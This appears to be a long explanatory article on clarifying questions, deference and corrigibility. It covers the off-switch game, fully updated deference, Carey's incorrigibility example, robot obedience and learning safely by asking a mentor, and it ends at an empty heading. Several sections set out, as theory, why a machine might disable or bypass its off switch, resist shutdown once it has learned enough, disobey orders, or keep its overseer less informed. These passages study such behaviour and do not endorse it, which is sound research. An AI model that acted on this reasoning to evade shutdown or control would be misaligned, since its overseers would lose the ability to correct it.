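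The researchers also tested a less cooperative user, who answered a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR's predictions didn't allow for this, but it still gave the most accurate final answers with both models tested. This is some evidence that the method can tolerate wrong assumptions about the user, at least when the user is vague rather than misleading.

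### Cooking breakfast for somebody else

The second experiment used ADAPT, a simulated household in which an assistant prepares breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or wanting drinks served first. The score is the percentage of a person's preferences that the assistant satisfies. REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking, while the competing methods could also ask along the way. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B.

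REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences after about two questions. Reflection-DPO, a policy fine-tuned for this task, satisfied 43% to 44% after nearly ten. REVOIR's prompts included some people's full preference profiles as examples, and its higher figure comes from an easier test in which it cooked for one of those people. The next table covers only people whose profiles were not among the examples.

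| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

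Much of the improvement comes from how REVOIR represents its belief about a person's preferences. One version treats each guess as a complete profile of the person. The other keeps a separate probability for each preference, so an answer about milk can change the belief about milk without changing the others. Both versions use the same rule for when to ask, and both asked roughly two questions. Without examples, the version with whole profiles did no better than the ordinary agent, so the rule alone can't explain REVOIR's lead over the fine-tuned policy.

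REVOIR may also have stopped asking questions too soon. It stopped after two because it estimated that no single further question would raise the expected score by more than 0.05 percentage points, the small penalty (0.0005) that the researchers had set for each question. But an assistant that knew all the preferences scored 9.5 points higher than REVOIR did with examples, so there was still plenty to learn.

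That estimate considers only one question at a time, since it assumes that the assistant will act as soon as it gets the next answer. Suppose somebody asks an assistant to book "the usual table", and there are two possible restaurants and two possible evenings, all equally likely. A booking is worth 1 if both the restaurant and the evening are right, and 0 otherwise. Booking now has a 25% chance of success, and asking one question first raises this to 50%. If each question subtracts 0.3, asking one and then booking is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, less than the 0.25 from booking at once, so REVOIR wouldn't ask. But asking both questions is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list the one-step estimate as a limitation, along with the lack of tests on real users.

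None of the models tested was among the strongest available when the paper came out in September 2026. A stronger model might generate the right meaning more often and simulate users better, both of which would help REVOIR. It might also need fewer questions to begin with.

### What a request means and what a person values

The two experiments involve different kinds of uncertainty. The film question is about what the user's words refer to. The breakfast questions are about the user's personal tastes, and the assistant would need to ask them even if the request were clear. Neither experiment measures how much a person cares about others.

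An assistant that finds out what "save the food" means knows what to do today, but it may not know why the owner wants it done. An owner who wants somebody to eat the food may just need the freezer space. If the assistant records this owner as altruistic, it may later give away food the owner wanted to keep.

The answer to a question about values can be useful beyond the current conversation. In the surplus food example, learning whether the owner was altruistic was worth 1.5 at even odds. If asking subtracts 2 from the outcome's value, the question isn't worth asking for a single decision. But if the same decision comes up every week for ten weeks, the answer is worth 15. An assistant using REVOIR would still never ask, because REVOIR counts only the benefit within the current conversation. An assistant with a memory would need to count the benefit to later tasks and allow for the owner's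 values changing.

The assistant can also trust some answers more than others. People usually know which film they had in mind, but they may not have settled views about who should get their food. In the kidney studies, people sometimes answered the same moral question differently on different days. The simulated user in the breakfast test has a fixed list of preferences and never does this, so the test makes questions about what people want look more reliable than they are.

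### Who loses when an assistant guesses

An assistant that guesses well on average can still guess badly for the same people every time. Park, Donahue and Raghavan study this with a simple model in *When to Ask a Question*. Each user has several yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, though users' preferences occasionally differ from their group's. The assistant asks about some of the preferences and guesses the rest. A user's score is the number of preferences the output matches, minus the number of questions they answered.

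Suppose a travel assistant has to make ten choices for an itinerary. Suppose also that 90% of travellers prefer expensive options, 10% prefer cheap ones, and travellers depart from their group's taste on 5% of choices. (These numbers are not from the paper.) Without asking, the assistant picks the expensive option every time, but it can usually learn which group the traveller belongs to by asking one question.

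| Travellers | Score with no questions | Score with one question |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Minority (10%) | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| Average | 8.6 | 8.1 |

An assistant that maximises the average score doesn't ask, and the minority get an itinerary that is almost entirely wrong. One question would raise their score by 7.6 points and lower everybody else's by 1.4. If the groups were the same size, the average without a question would be only 5, and the assistant would ask. The assistant is therefore more likely to guess wrong about a traveller who belongs to a small group, and less likely to check.

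Park and colleagues show that as an assistant puts more weight on the worst-off users, the best number of questions can rise and then fall, even to zero. In their model, asking a question lowers the score by as much as a right guess raises it, so a user scores 0 if the assistant guesses wrong on everything it didn't ask about, however many questions it asks. Because questions can't raise that minimum, an assistant that gives weight only to the worst-off should make such users as rare as possible by guessing the opposite of what the least likely kind of user would want.

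The researchers then used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and counted each person's top two as liked. Each question now took 0.3 off a user's score. The best number of questions was four when only the average score mattered, and all ten when the planner was strongly averse to inequality. This result doesn't clearly support asking more for the sake of fairness, because it depends on how the program filled in the preferences it hadn't asked about. It always chose the most likely values, whatever the planner cared about. If it had instead guessed that each person liked none of the ten, it would have been wrong exactly twice for everyone. Every user would then score 8 without any questions, compared with 7 when the program asks about all ten. By the paper's measure, that guess is just as fair as asking and leaves everyone better off, even though it doesn't identify any sushi a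 person likes.

If corrections are easy, answering first can be better on average without making the minority worse off. In the film example, suppose having to correct the assistant reduces the value of the answer by 0.1. If the assistant answers first, the people who meant the remake get 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the same as if it asked, and everybody else gets 1 instead of 0.9. If a correction reduces the value by 0.3, answering first is still better on average, at 0.94, but the people who meant the remake get only 0.7. People with unusual tastes may end up correcting their assistant every day, and an average over users doesn't show that the burden keeps falling on the same people.

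### Developers' rules and deployed agents

OpenAI's first published rules for its models, described in *Introducing the Model Spec*, include "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and might misunderstand and delete all the files. The assistant should therefore consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate".

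This is close to a verbal description of value of information, since an assumption that wouldn't change the action doesn't need checking. The passage doesn't specify how much difference is enough, or how to weigh it against the user's time. OpenAI revised the rules in August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* don't mention clarifying questions, though they include some unspecified small edits.

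Anthropic says it trains its Claude models to ask when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 500,000 sessions, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became harder, the rate at which the agent stopped on its own also rose faster than the rate at which users interrupted it.

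This is consistent with the finding that reasoning models ask less when they reason more, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied the effort spent on the same questions, whereas Anthropic compared different tasks. Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, could also affect how often Claude asks. To find out whether the questions were worth asking, researchers would have to compare the results with what Claude would have done without the answers.

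Claude, which also classified the stops, attributed only 13% of them to vague or incomplete instructions. In 35%, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, which may be a question about taste. Another 21% were to gather test results or diagnostic information, 12% to request missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. An agent that understood every request perfectly would still need to stop in many of these cases.

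Users also seem to move, with experience, from approving actions in advance to correcting them afterwards. By default, Claude Code needs the user's permission for each action. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

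This change is probably sensible for many coding tasks, because approving every step takes time and a programmer can often undo a bad edit. It may also reflect who stays with the product, since people who dislike working this way may never reach 750 sessions. This approach works only if users keep watching. The study counts the times they stepped in, so it can't show how many mistakes they missed after they stopped approving each action.

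## A machine that lets itself be switched off

Users who let a coding agent run and step in when it goes wrong rely on it to stop when told. A machine that pursues a goal has a reason not to stop, even without a built-in urge to survive, because a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed that, in their model, a machine does better to leave its off switch alone if it is unsure what the person wants and expects the person's decision to reflect what they want. Leaving the decision to the person, called *deferral*, is then a way of asking what they want.

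### The off-switch game

The machine is deciding whether to take an action, such as giving away the surplus food. It can act without consulting anyone, for instance by disabling its off switch first, it can switch itself off, or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows U.

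A machine that decides alone will act if U is positive on average and switch itself off otherwise, so its choice is worth max(E[U], 0), where E is the average over its belief. A perfectly rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, which makes waiting worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value of learning whether the action is good, and it can't be negative. In the surplus food example, donating is worth 3 more than storing to an altruistic owner and 4 less to a selfish one. If the two types are equally likely, a machine that decides alone would store the food. If it proposes donating and waits, the altruist agrees and the selfish owner refuses, so the average gain is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, the same as from asking about the owner's type.

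For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is worth μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, this is 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083, compared with 1 for acting at once.

| Mean of U (standard deviation 1) | Chance that the action is harmful | Average harm if it is | Gain from deferring |
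|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.37 | 0.0085 |

The gain from deferring is the chance of harm multiplied by the average harm. It stays above zero as long as the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, so a machine that loses nothing by deferring to a rational person never has a reason to disable the switch. But the gain soon becomes so small that the machine in the last row would act without asking if waiting reduced the payoff by just 0.01.

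The person's decision also has to depend on U. If a coin toss decided whether the machine stopped, waiting would be worth only some fraction of E[U], which is never better than the best choice the machine could make alone.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. The car can work out what it should do and the toddler can't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

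To model people who are more reliable than toddlers but still make mistakes, they assume that a person allows the action with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

A higher β means more mistakes, and mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. With a normal belief, the gain from deferring becomes

σ² × (average slope of the formula above) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the machine)

The first part measures how closely the person's decision follows U, and it counts for more when the machine is less certain. The second part is what the machine would lose if the person overruled it at random.

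These formulas imply a limit on β that is not in the paper. Suppose μ is positive, so the machine would otherwise act. Deferring then makes a difference only when the person stops the action, which loses U if the action is worth U and saves U if it is worth −U. An action worth U is exp(2μU/σ²) times as likely as one worth −U, but the person is exp(U/β) times as likely to stop the one worth −U. The expected losses and savings balance when β = σ²/(2μ), and deferring is worse than acting when β is higher.

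At a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the limit for β is 0.5. A person at this limit makes the wrong decision 12% of the time when 1 point is at stake. If the mean is 2, the limit falls to 0.25, and the error rate for the same stake is 1.8%. When the mean is 0, the machine has no better guess of its own, so deferring helps as long as the person does better than chance.

Deferring to an unreliable person is also riskier than asking them, because a machine can ignore an answer it doesn't trust but can't ignore the switch without taking the decision away from the person. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that its owner is altruistic, and owners make the wrong choice 20% of the time. Asking was worth nothing in that case, because the assistant would donate the food whatever the owner said. If the owner has a working switch, though, some altruists will stop the donation by mistake, and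 the average gain over storing the food falls from 2.3 to 2.08.

Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy reading of each customer's preferences. Making the robot give the reading too little weight made it more likely to defer, but also less useful, because it still needed the reading to choose which action to propose. Its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

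### When the action affects other people

So far U has been the person's own valuation. Many actions also affect other people, and whether the person stops an action that harms others depends on how much the person cares about them. In a constructed example, an action gives the person 2 and everybody else combined either 1 or −3, with equal probability, and only the person knows which.

A person with altruism coefficient α values the harmless version at 2 × (1 − α) + α = 2 − α, and always allows it. They value the harmful version at 2 × (1 − α) − 3α = 2 − 5α, which is negative only if α is above 0.4. Anyone less altruistic than that allows both versions.

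Suppose the machine gives everyone's payoff equal weight. The harmless version adds up to 3 and the harmful one to −1, so acting is worth 1 on average. Deferring to a selfish person is also worth 1, because they never use the switch. Deferring to somebody with an α above 0.4 is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. If deferring costs 0.2, it pays only when the chance of such a person is above 0.2/0.5, or 40%. (This has nothing to do with the 0.4 for α.)

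The machine now has a reason to find out how altruistic the person is. It had no such reason in the food example when it gave everyone equal weight, because it already knew how donating would affect the neighbours. Here it relies on the person to reveal the harm, and only an altruistic person will. If there is a 40% chance that the person is altruistic, learning their α first is worth 0.12, because the machine can then accept the 0.2 loss only where it helps. Simply asking whether the action would hurt anybody wouldn't work, because a selfish person gains 2 by denying it.

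If the machine serves only the person, the result is different and depends on what "serving" means. The table shows the gain from deferring, before subtracting any cost, when the machine knows α but not the effect on others.

| Person's α | Machine gives everyone equal weight | Machine uses the person's own weights | Machine counts only what the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
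| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | −1 |

A machine that uses the person's own weights, as in an assistance game, never loses by deferring to a rational person. It also has no objection when a selfish person lets the harm through, because by that person's values nothing has gone wrong. It may defer less often, too. If the person's α is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, it gains 0.125 on average, which doesn't cover the cost of 0.2, while the machine with equal weights gains 0.25. (The choice of scale matters again here. Measured with λ, both machines would gain 0.25.)

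A machine that counts only what the person gets misjudges altruists. The action always gives them 2, yet they stop it half the time. To this machine they look like the toddler in the car, and by its own measure it would do better to disable the switch.

Extreme altruism can also make the switch less useful to a machine that gives everyone equal weight. If the action lowered others' payoff by only 1, it would still do more good than harm, but anybody with an α above 2/3 would stop it. The best person to defer to has an α of 0.5 and so weighs payoffs as the machine does.

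### When the machine has learned enough

As a machine learns, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer. At a mean of 1, halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the gain from deferring from 0.083 to 0.0042. The limit on β falls to a quarter of its earlier value, so consulting the person is worthwhile only if they almost never make mistakes.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this into a general objection, associated with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a machine thinks that one of three goals is right and starts pursuing the first. It sees its programmers heading for the off switch and concludes that the first goal must be wrong. It could now pursue a compromise between the other two, or let the programmers switch it off and pursue the right one themselves. If the compromise would be worth 4 under either goal, and the programmers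 would achieve 6 under whichever is right, it should let them. (The numbers are invented.)

But the machine could also avoid being switched off, find out which goal is right, and pursue that goal itself. If it is more capable than the programmers, it might achieve 10. A machine that expects to learn the answer later therefore has a reason to resist being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their model, where the switch is the machine's only source of information. With other sources, they write, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

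Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using the example of a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Not knowing the colour doesn't give the machine a reason to defer to people, because it can get the same information by asking them, without giving up control. Once they tell it the colour is red, it no longer needs them.

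Making the machine believe that it can't learn the right goal doesn't make it defer to people either. A machine defers because it expects people's behaviour to follow the right goal, so that it can learn the goal by watching them. If it thinks their behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, it has no reason to defer. Uncertainty that no observation could resolve has no effect, because the machine averages over the possible goals and acts as if the average were its goal.

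According to Astral Codex Ten, Stuart Russell replied that the machine would let people switch it off for the reasons given in the original work, with its belief starting out vague and narrowing gradually. He also argued that a method for learning values is real progress even if it isn't the values themselves, just as writing down a correct algorithm for square roots is better than guessing one. Yudkowsky agreed that such a method is probably much simpler than a full description of what people want, but said that if it leads to the wrong values, the machine will pursue those and still won't let anybody stop it.

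They also disagreed about whether anyone can build such a machine. Yudkowsky's side held that nobody knows how to give an AI this kind of uncertainty about its goal. Russell answered that, at most, this is true of deep learning systems, and that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. REVOIR keeps explicit probabilities, but it uses them only to decide when to ask, and they don't help make the underlying language model accept being stopped.

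Much of the dispute is about whether the machine's list of possible goals includes the right one. If it does, and the machine also has a correct model of how people's choices relate to their values, then a machine that has learned everything would refuse to stop only when stopping would be worse for people, which would be hard to object to. But people want an off switch largely because they expect to get the list or the model wrong. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* calls for a machine that allows for the chance that its whole formula for learning from people is wrong, without treating this as just another possibility to average over. Nobody in this exchange offers a way to build one.

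### A mistake outside the machine's uncertainty

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can have this effect. A machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ, and the machine can learn it from the person's orders.

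In 10% of cases, the programmers have got a sign wrong, and the machine calculates the value of the risky option as 2 + 52θ. It therefore chooses this option whatever θ is, even when ordered to take the safe one. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, the result is −50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and no other case can yield more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

Adding an off switch that the machine can ignore changes nothing. The faulty machine is uncertain about θ, but carrying on looks better to it than stopping whichever value θ takes. The person does better if the machine has to obey the switch. They can then order the safe option every time, and order a shutdown if the machine ignores that order. A working machine gives them 1 and a faulty one gives them 0, for an average of 0.9.

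The gain disappears again if the faulty machine can bypass the switch. Carey considers rewarding the machine for accepting a shutdown, but if the reward is large, the working machine shuts down too. Another approach gives the machine exactly the reward it would have earned by carrying on. This works if bypassing the switch would leave the machine slightly worse off, but fails if it would leave the machine slightly better off, for instance because it could use the switch's parts for something else.

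The example looks dramatic because the loss is 50. With a loss of 10, the average would be about 0.95 even without a switch. But the faulty machine would ignore the order to stop in either case, because being uncertain about θ doesn't protect it against errors in everything else. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module whose code engineers can verify. He says the machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks this is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

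### Orders that the machine can't explain

Machines also have to decide whether to follow orders unrelated to shutdown. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at each step and can carry it out or do something else. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that has seen many orders can work out what the person wants better than any single order reveals, and can correct the person's mistakes.

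Such a robot becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows orders only when they are right. People who make many mistakes eventually benefit most, but this takes longer because their orders are worse evidence of what they want. This is fully updated deference, and it leaves the owner better off if the robot's model is correct.

A robot that can refuse orders can leave its owner worse off if its model of the owner's values is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated robots choosing among ten actions for an owner who cared about ten features of the outcome. A robot whose model left out some of those features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that followed every order.

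The missing feature could be the effect on other people. In an invented example, an assistant describes outcomes only by what its owner gets, and assumes the owner prefers more to less. The owner tells it to donate some food, which would give the owner −2, while storing it would give 2. No belief the assistant could hold about the owner would explain this order, so it treats the order as a mistake and stores the food. If it could also consider how much the owner values what the neighbours get, it could explain the order and would be more likely to follow it.

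A machine could also lose features it once had. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a system able to modify itself might discard concepts such as consent or harm because they seem unnecessary for its narrow task. It would then treat corrections about them as noise or isolated exceptions. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not claim to have shown this in deployed systems.

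Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation, and tests whether its model can explain each order individually. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. This check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

The check relies on the robot estimating the person's weights by maximum likelihood. A robot that learns this way is at least as likely to follow a person's first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of their preferences. Its behavior also doesn't depend on how error-prone it thinks the person is, whereas the theoretically best robot's behavior does. An approximate method may therefore be safer when the designer is unsure about the model.

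Carey points out that the check can miss errors. A person might always choose a good action over a bad one, while a robot that can't tell the two apart always performs the bad one. As far as the robot can tell, it predicts every choice correctly, so it passes the check. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every instruction to do so.

A person may be unable to correct a machine even if its list of goals is complete. In Lazarski and Fisac's block example, the ordinary robot's list included both possible shapes, but the robot could start out so sure of the wrong one that no move the person made would get it to build the right one. A switch that cuts the power doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs.

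### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

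| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best rule is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 by running old code without asking and waiting only with new code. This is better because old code can do little harm, and the person's rule would block it on version 1.0, the only version where it works. So a machine may bypass the switch even when it shares the payoff of a perfectly rational person.

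Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer if the person has all the information it has, and never needs to defer if it has all the information the person has. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. A second version of the example has three equally likely operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code.

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
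|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit, the assistant waits with both types of code, and the average is 1. If the person sees the full number, they can refuse type B on 1.0 and allow it on 1.1. But that rule is wrong for type A on both versions, so the assistant now runs type A without asking. The average rises to 1.33, and the person decides half as often.

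Garber and colleagues warn that a higher average payoff is not always better, because the payoff may leave out some of what people want. A machine that bypasses the switch to raise the payoff could then be acting against people's wishes. The proofs also assume that consulting the person is free and that the game has only one round. Garber and colleagues note that Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave had already shown that the main results of the original game depend on deferral being free.

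Another difficulty is that a decision to wait can reveal information. When the assistant waits in the first example, a person who knows its policy can conclude that the code is new. Some people won't draw such conclusions, and extra information can then even lower the average payoff. A machine might therefore have a reason to keep the person less informed.

One remedy is for the machine to report what it knows. If the assistant in the first example tells the person which type of code it has, the person can allow the two good combinations and refuse the others, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The assistant can then always defer. Partial reports are less dependable, and Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one more possible message changes the machine from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

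Reports and decisions also take up people's time. Suppose, as an extension not in the paper, that each decision lowers the person's payoff by c. Reporting and waiting every time is then worth 2 − c, and waiting only with new code is worth 1.75 − c/2. If c is above 0.5, the assistant should run old code without asking. If c is below 0.5, it should always report and let the person decide. However, the person can rely on its reports only as long as it shares their payoff.

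## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

Most of the machines described so far can recover from mistakes they make while learning. Geary and colleagues' car could attempt a risky merge to find out whether a driver would make room, because later successes could make up for a failure, but a real car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, and the learner can't tell which is which. If it has to find out by trying, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Most theories of learning avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any error, or that somebody periodically resets it. Others compare the learner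 only with the best it could still do from its current position, so a learner in Hell counts as performing perfectly because nothing it does there can change its rewards.

### A mentor and a limited number of questions

A machine that can't safely experiment can still ask someone who knows what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024, presented at ICML 2025), Plaut, Zhu and Russell study when this is enough. In each of T rounds, the machine sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do.

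The payoff of an action is the probability that it won't cause a catastrophe in that round, where a catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T rounds safely. The machine's *regret* is

the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − the machine's chance of avoiding catastrophe

The machine never receives the payoffs, because in real life people can observe whether an accident happened but not how likely it was. The aim is for both regret and the share of rounds with a question to approach zero as T grows.

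This is stricter than the field's usual aim, which is for the average loss per round to shrink. Even an extra risk of 0.1% per round adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 rounds.

### Why a good mentor may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if a machine asks its mentor for help in an ever smaller share of rounds, its regret can approach 1 in the worst case. The machine is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would never cause one.

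The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the machine find it in another. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. The machine never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it will guess wrong in about half of those. It will therefore take about 450,000 wrong actions. Even if each one carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, the machine has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

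The positive result needs two assumptions. One is that the mentor follows a fairly simple pattern, from a family given to the machine in advance. A rule such as "give the food away if it has been out for less than some number of hours" is simple enough, but a separate arbitrary answer for every minute isn't. If the situations are reasonably spread out, the family must have a finite *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how many arbitrary patterns it can fit. If an adversary can choose the situations one by one, the family must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is stricter.

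The other assumption is *local generalisation*, meaning that what the machine learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. If the machine is in situation x but uses the mentor's action for situation x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe may differ from that of the right action by at most

L × the distance between x and x′

where L is a constant that the machine doesn't need to know. Plaut and colleagues prove that even a simple mentor isn't enough without this assumption.

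### Deciding about leftovers

The algorithm combines a program that predicts the mentor's choices with a check for unfamiliar situations. The program gives a weight to each rule the mentor might be following. It occasionally asks the mentor what to do, at random times, and reduces the weight of rules that predicted the wrong answer. Before acting on a prediction, the algorithm finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the predicted action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the algorithm asks the mentor.

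Suppose the surplus food assistant must decide whether to give leftovers to the neighbours or bin them. Food is safe for the first four hours out of the fridge. After that, each further hour raises the risk of serious illness by 1 percentage point, so L is 0.01 per hour. The owner bins anything that has been out for more than four hours. The assistant doesn't know any of this, and it asks the owner unless the owner has already chosen the action it is considering for food that had been out for the same time, give or take half an hour.

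| Hours out | Assistant's prediction | Nearest case with that answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Give away | None | Asks; the owner gives it away |
| 2.3 | Give away | 2.0 | Gives it away |
| 7.0 | Give away | 2.0 | Asks; the owner bins it |
| 6.8 | Bin | 7.0 | Bins it |
| 3.9 | Give away | 2.0 | Asks; the owner gives it away |
| 4.2 | Give away | 3.9 | Gives it away, though the owner would have binned it |

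The last decision is a mistake, but it carries a risk of only 0.2%. No mistake can carry a risk above 0.5%, because the assistant never gives food away more than half an hour past a case the owner approved. Still, repeating this mistake every day for a year would give a 52% chance of making somebody seriously ill. The random questions are meant to prevent this. Once the owner has binned food that was out for 4.2 hours, the assistant gives less weight to rules that would lead it to give such food away. The total regret is at most the number of mistakes multiplied by L and the distance limit, so it stays small if mistakes are rare and minor.

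Plaut and colleagues also give a version with explicit limits for situations described by a single number. It divides the range of that number into short intervals, asks once in each, and splits an interval in half after using its answer many times. For leftovers that have been out for up to ten hours, 2,800 questions are enough to keep the regret below 1 percentage point over 10,000 decisions. Over a million decisions, 28,000 questions are enough, so the share of decisions that need a question falls from 28% to 2.8%. These are worst-case limits, so the assistant may need far fewer questions. Even so, a household that made one such decision a day would take 27 years to reach 10,000.

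### Rewards as well as safety

If the assistant knew that binning food was harmless, it could avoid every catastrophe by binning everything. The model does not penalize this, because its payoffs count only catastrophes. The follow-up paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, adds ordinary rewards and lets each action affect which situations come next. It compares the machine with a mentor who starts from the same place but chooses their own actions, so a machine that ends up in Hell no longer counts as successful if the mentor would have reached Heaven.

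Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the same algorithm earns nearly as much per round as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. They treat any lasting change for the worse as a possible catastrophe. A machine that avoids such changes about as well as the mentor will end up in situations about as good as the mentor's.

The difficulty is how long this takes. If n numbers describe a situation, the proven limits on the average loss and on the share of rounds with a question both shrink roughly in proportion to

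1 ÷ T^(1/(2n + 2))

Halving these limits takes 16 times as many rounds with one number and about 4 million times as many with ten, because the machine then has to ask about every region of a much larger space. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm "is not ready for practical usage". They suggest starting with a collection of the mentor's past decisions, so that the machine doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

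### Unfamiliar cases and valuable questions

An assistant that weighs the value of information can also account for irreparable harm by giving it a very large negative utility. Suppose serious illness has a utility of −1,000 and asking a question has a utility of −0.1. If the assistant would otherwise give the food away, it should ask when the probability of illness is above 1 in 10,000. But it needs a reliable estimate of that probability. If it has never seen a dish of wild mushrooms and initially estimates the risk at 1 in 100,000, it won't ask.

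The distance rule needs no such estimate and no prior belief about what the owner values. A system following it asks because it has never had an answer about anything like the mushrooms. Earlier work on learning from a mentor often started from a prior, which has to include the true state of the world among its possibilities and be simple enough to update. Plaut and colleagues avoid priors because of these requirements, but think it would be premature to give up on them entirely.

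The distance rule can waste questions because it makes the assistant ask even about an unfamiliar biscuit that couldn't hurt anybody. It also assigns no penalty to asking. The follow-up paper treats the number of questions and the regret as separate aims because it is unclear how to trade one off against the other. The rule also ignores how much is at stake. If each extra hour out of the fridge were ten times as dangerous, the assistant wouldn't ask any more often.

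### Dangers the machine doesn't notice

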